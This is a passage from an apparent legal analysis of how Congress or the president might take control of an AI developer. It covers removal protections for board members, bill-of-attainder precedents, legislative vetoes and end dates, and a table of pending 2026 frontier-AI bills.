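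On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court ruled for a governor of the Federal Reserve. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' job protection because of the Reserve's "distinct historical tradition". *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes a narrower ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case. The decision would not help a new AI board much under either reading, because the board would have no history.

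Congress can still slow a president down by requiring quorums and supermajority votes, as the Congressional Research Service suggests. A law could require four of five board members, each confirmed by the Senate, to approve any change to the example company's usage limits. The president could fire members who refused, but the Senate would then have to confirm replacements before the board could act. These rules might also leave the board unable to respond to a real emergency.

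The ruling came eleven days after Senator Sanders introduced his bill for public ownership of AI stock. The president could probably fire any member of the bill's bipartisan commission once they took office. The commission's shareholder votes could replace a company's board, though supporters could argue that casting those votes is not the same as enforcing a law against a private party.

### A law that names one company

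A takeover law that named the example company would invite the claim that it was a bill of attainder.

The government's best precedent is *Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977). After Richard Nixon resigned, Congress ordered a federal agency to take custody of about 42 million pages of his papers and 880 tapes. Nixon objected that the law applied to no other president. The Court upheld it 7–2, calling him "a legitimate class of one" because his materials needed urgent protection and earlier presidents' papers were already in libraries. A law that singles someone out is a bill of attainder only if it also punishes. To decide whether this law did, the Court asked whether the burden resembled a traditional punishment, whether the law reasonably served another purpose, and whether Congress had meant to punish.

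Payment matters here too, because confiscation is one of the traditional punishments. The law on Nixon's papers required the government to pay him just compensation for any property it took. An appeals court later held that the government had taken his property, and in 2000 the government settled with his estate for $18 million.

TikTok made the same bill-of-attainder claim against the 2024 law that named it. The D.C. Circuit rejected the claim that December, holding that Congress was trying to prevent future harm and that a forced sale was not a punishment in the constitutional sense. The Supreme Court did not review that part of the ruling.

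But companies sometimes win. In 2002 a federal appeals court struck down a New York law that stopped the utility Consolidated Edison from charging its customers for an outage at its nuclear plant. Lawmakers had blamed the company for the outage and wanted it to bear the cost.

Congress could avoid most of the problem by writing a general rule that covers any developer that refuses a lawful order and whose model passes a certain level of ability. At first, the example company might be the only one covered. Its lawyers would then search the debates for lawmakers who said that the company deserved to suffer for defying the Pentagon. One such speech probably wouldn't be enough to show that Congress meant to punish the company, but many could be.

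### Vetoes and end dates

A Congress that gives the president this much power will want a way to take it back, but the Constitution does not allow a statute to let either house cancel a seizure by its own vote. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), an immigration judge had allowed Jagdish Chadha, a student from Kenya who had overstayed his visa, to remain in the United States. The House canceled that decision under a law that let either house do so. The Supreme Court held that the vote was a legislative act, so it needed the approval of both houses and had to go to the president for signature or veto.

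The 1943 act had a similar flaw. It let Congress end the act early by a resolution of both houses that never went to the president, which *Chadha* would now rule out.

Congress changed its other emergency laws after *Chadha*, and it can now end a national emergency only by a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. A president who had just taken over an AI company would presumably do the same.

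An end date works better because Congress can stop the takeover by doing nothing. The statute could say that any seizure ends after 60 days unless Congress passes a new law to extend it. The FRONTIER Act is milder: a final order lapses after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding. That forces an official to look at the facts again, but a single secretary could renew an order indefinitely.

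The Constitution does not require an end date for a takeover that Congress has authorized. But without one, the government would have trouble arguing that it had taken the company only temporarily, and it might owe the full price of the company instead of rent.

### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Most of the pending bills concern blocking or licensing models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier AI: the draft SAFE AI Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan has since revised. Each bill would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

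Two other proposals come closer to control. Sanders's stock bill would give the government half of each large developer and the votes that come with it. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would have the Energy Department test advanced models and suggest ways to manage superintelligence. Those suggestions could include nationalization, but the bill would not authorize anyone to carry it out.

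| Proposal | What the government could do | Type of power |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Suspend or restrict a model for renewable periods | Blocking |
| Anthropic's draft | Ask a court to block a model | Blocking |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones | Blocking |
| MONITOR Act | Approve or refuse each release of an advanced model | Licensing and blocking |
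| Sanders's superintelligence bill | Enforce a permanent ban through a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Prohibition |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill | Test models and study options, including nationalization | Testing and study |
| Sanders's stock bill | Own half of each large developer and vote the shares | Control |

In September, Sanders announced a bill to ban AI "superintelligence" (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence' as tech CEOs urge UN*). That month, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Anthropic promised to change its own draft bill after it was criticized (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

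Licensing could still give officials a lot of leverage, because they could hint that they would approve the example company's next model sooner if it dropped its limits on military use.

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would also make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, "including the President", to limit a developer's work on a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to require approval before foreign nationals could use two Anthropic models. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law unprecedented. The July text would bar officials from using export law this way because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Cimino says Anthropic's draft would instead leave export controls and the government's other national security powers in place.

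If the July text became law, a president who cited the risk of a catastrophe and seized the example company to shut down its model would violate an express prohibition, which would put the seizure in Jackson's lowest category. But the clause covers only actions that limit a developer's work and that officials take because of that risk. A president who wanted the weights for the military could avoid the clause by giving that as the reason.
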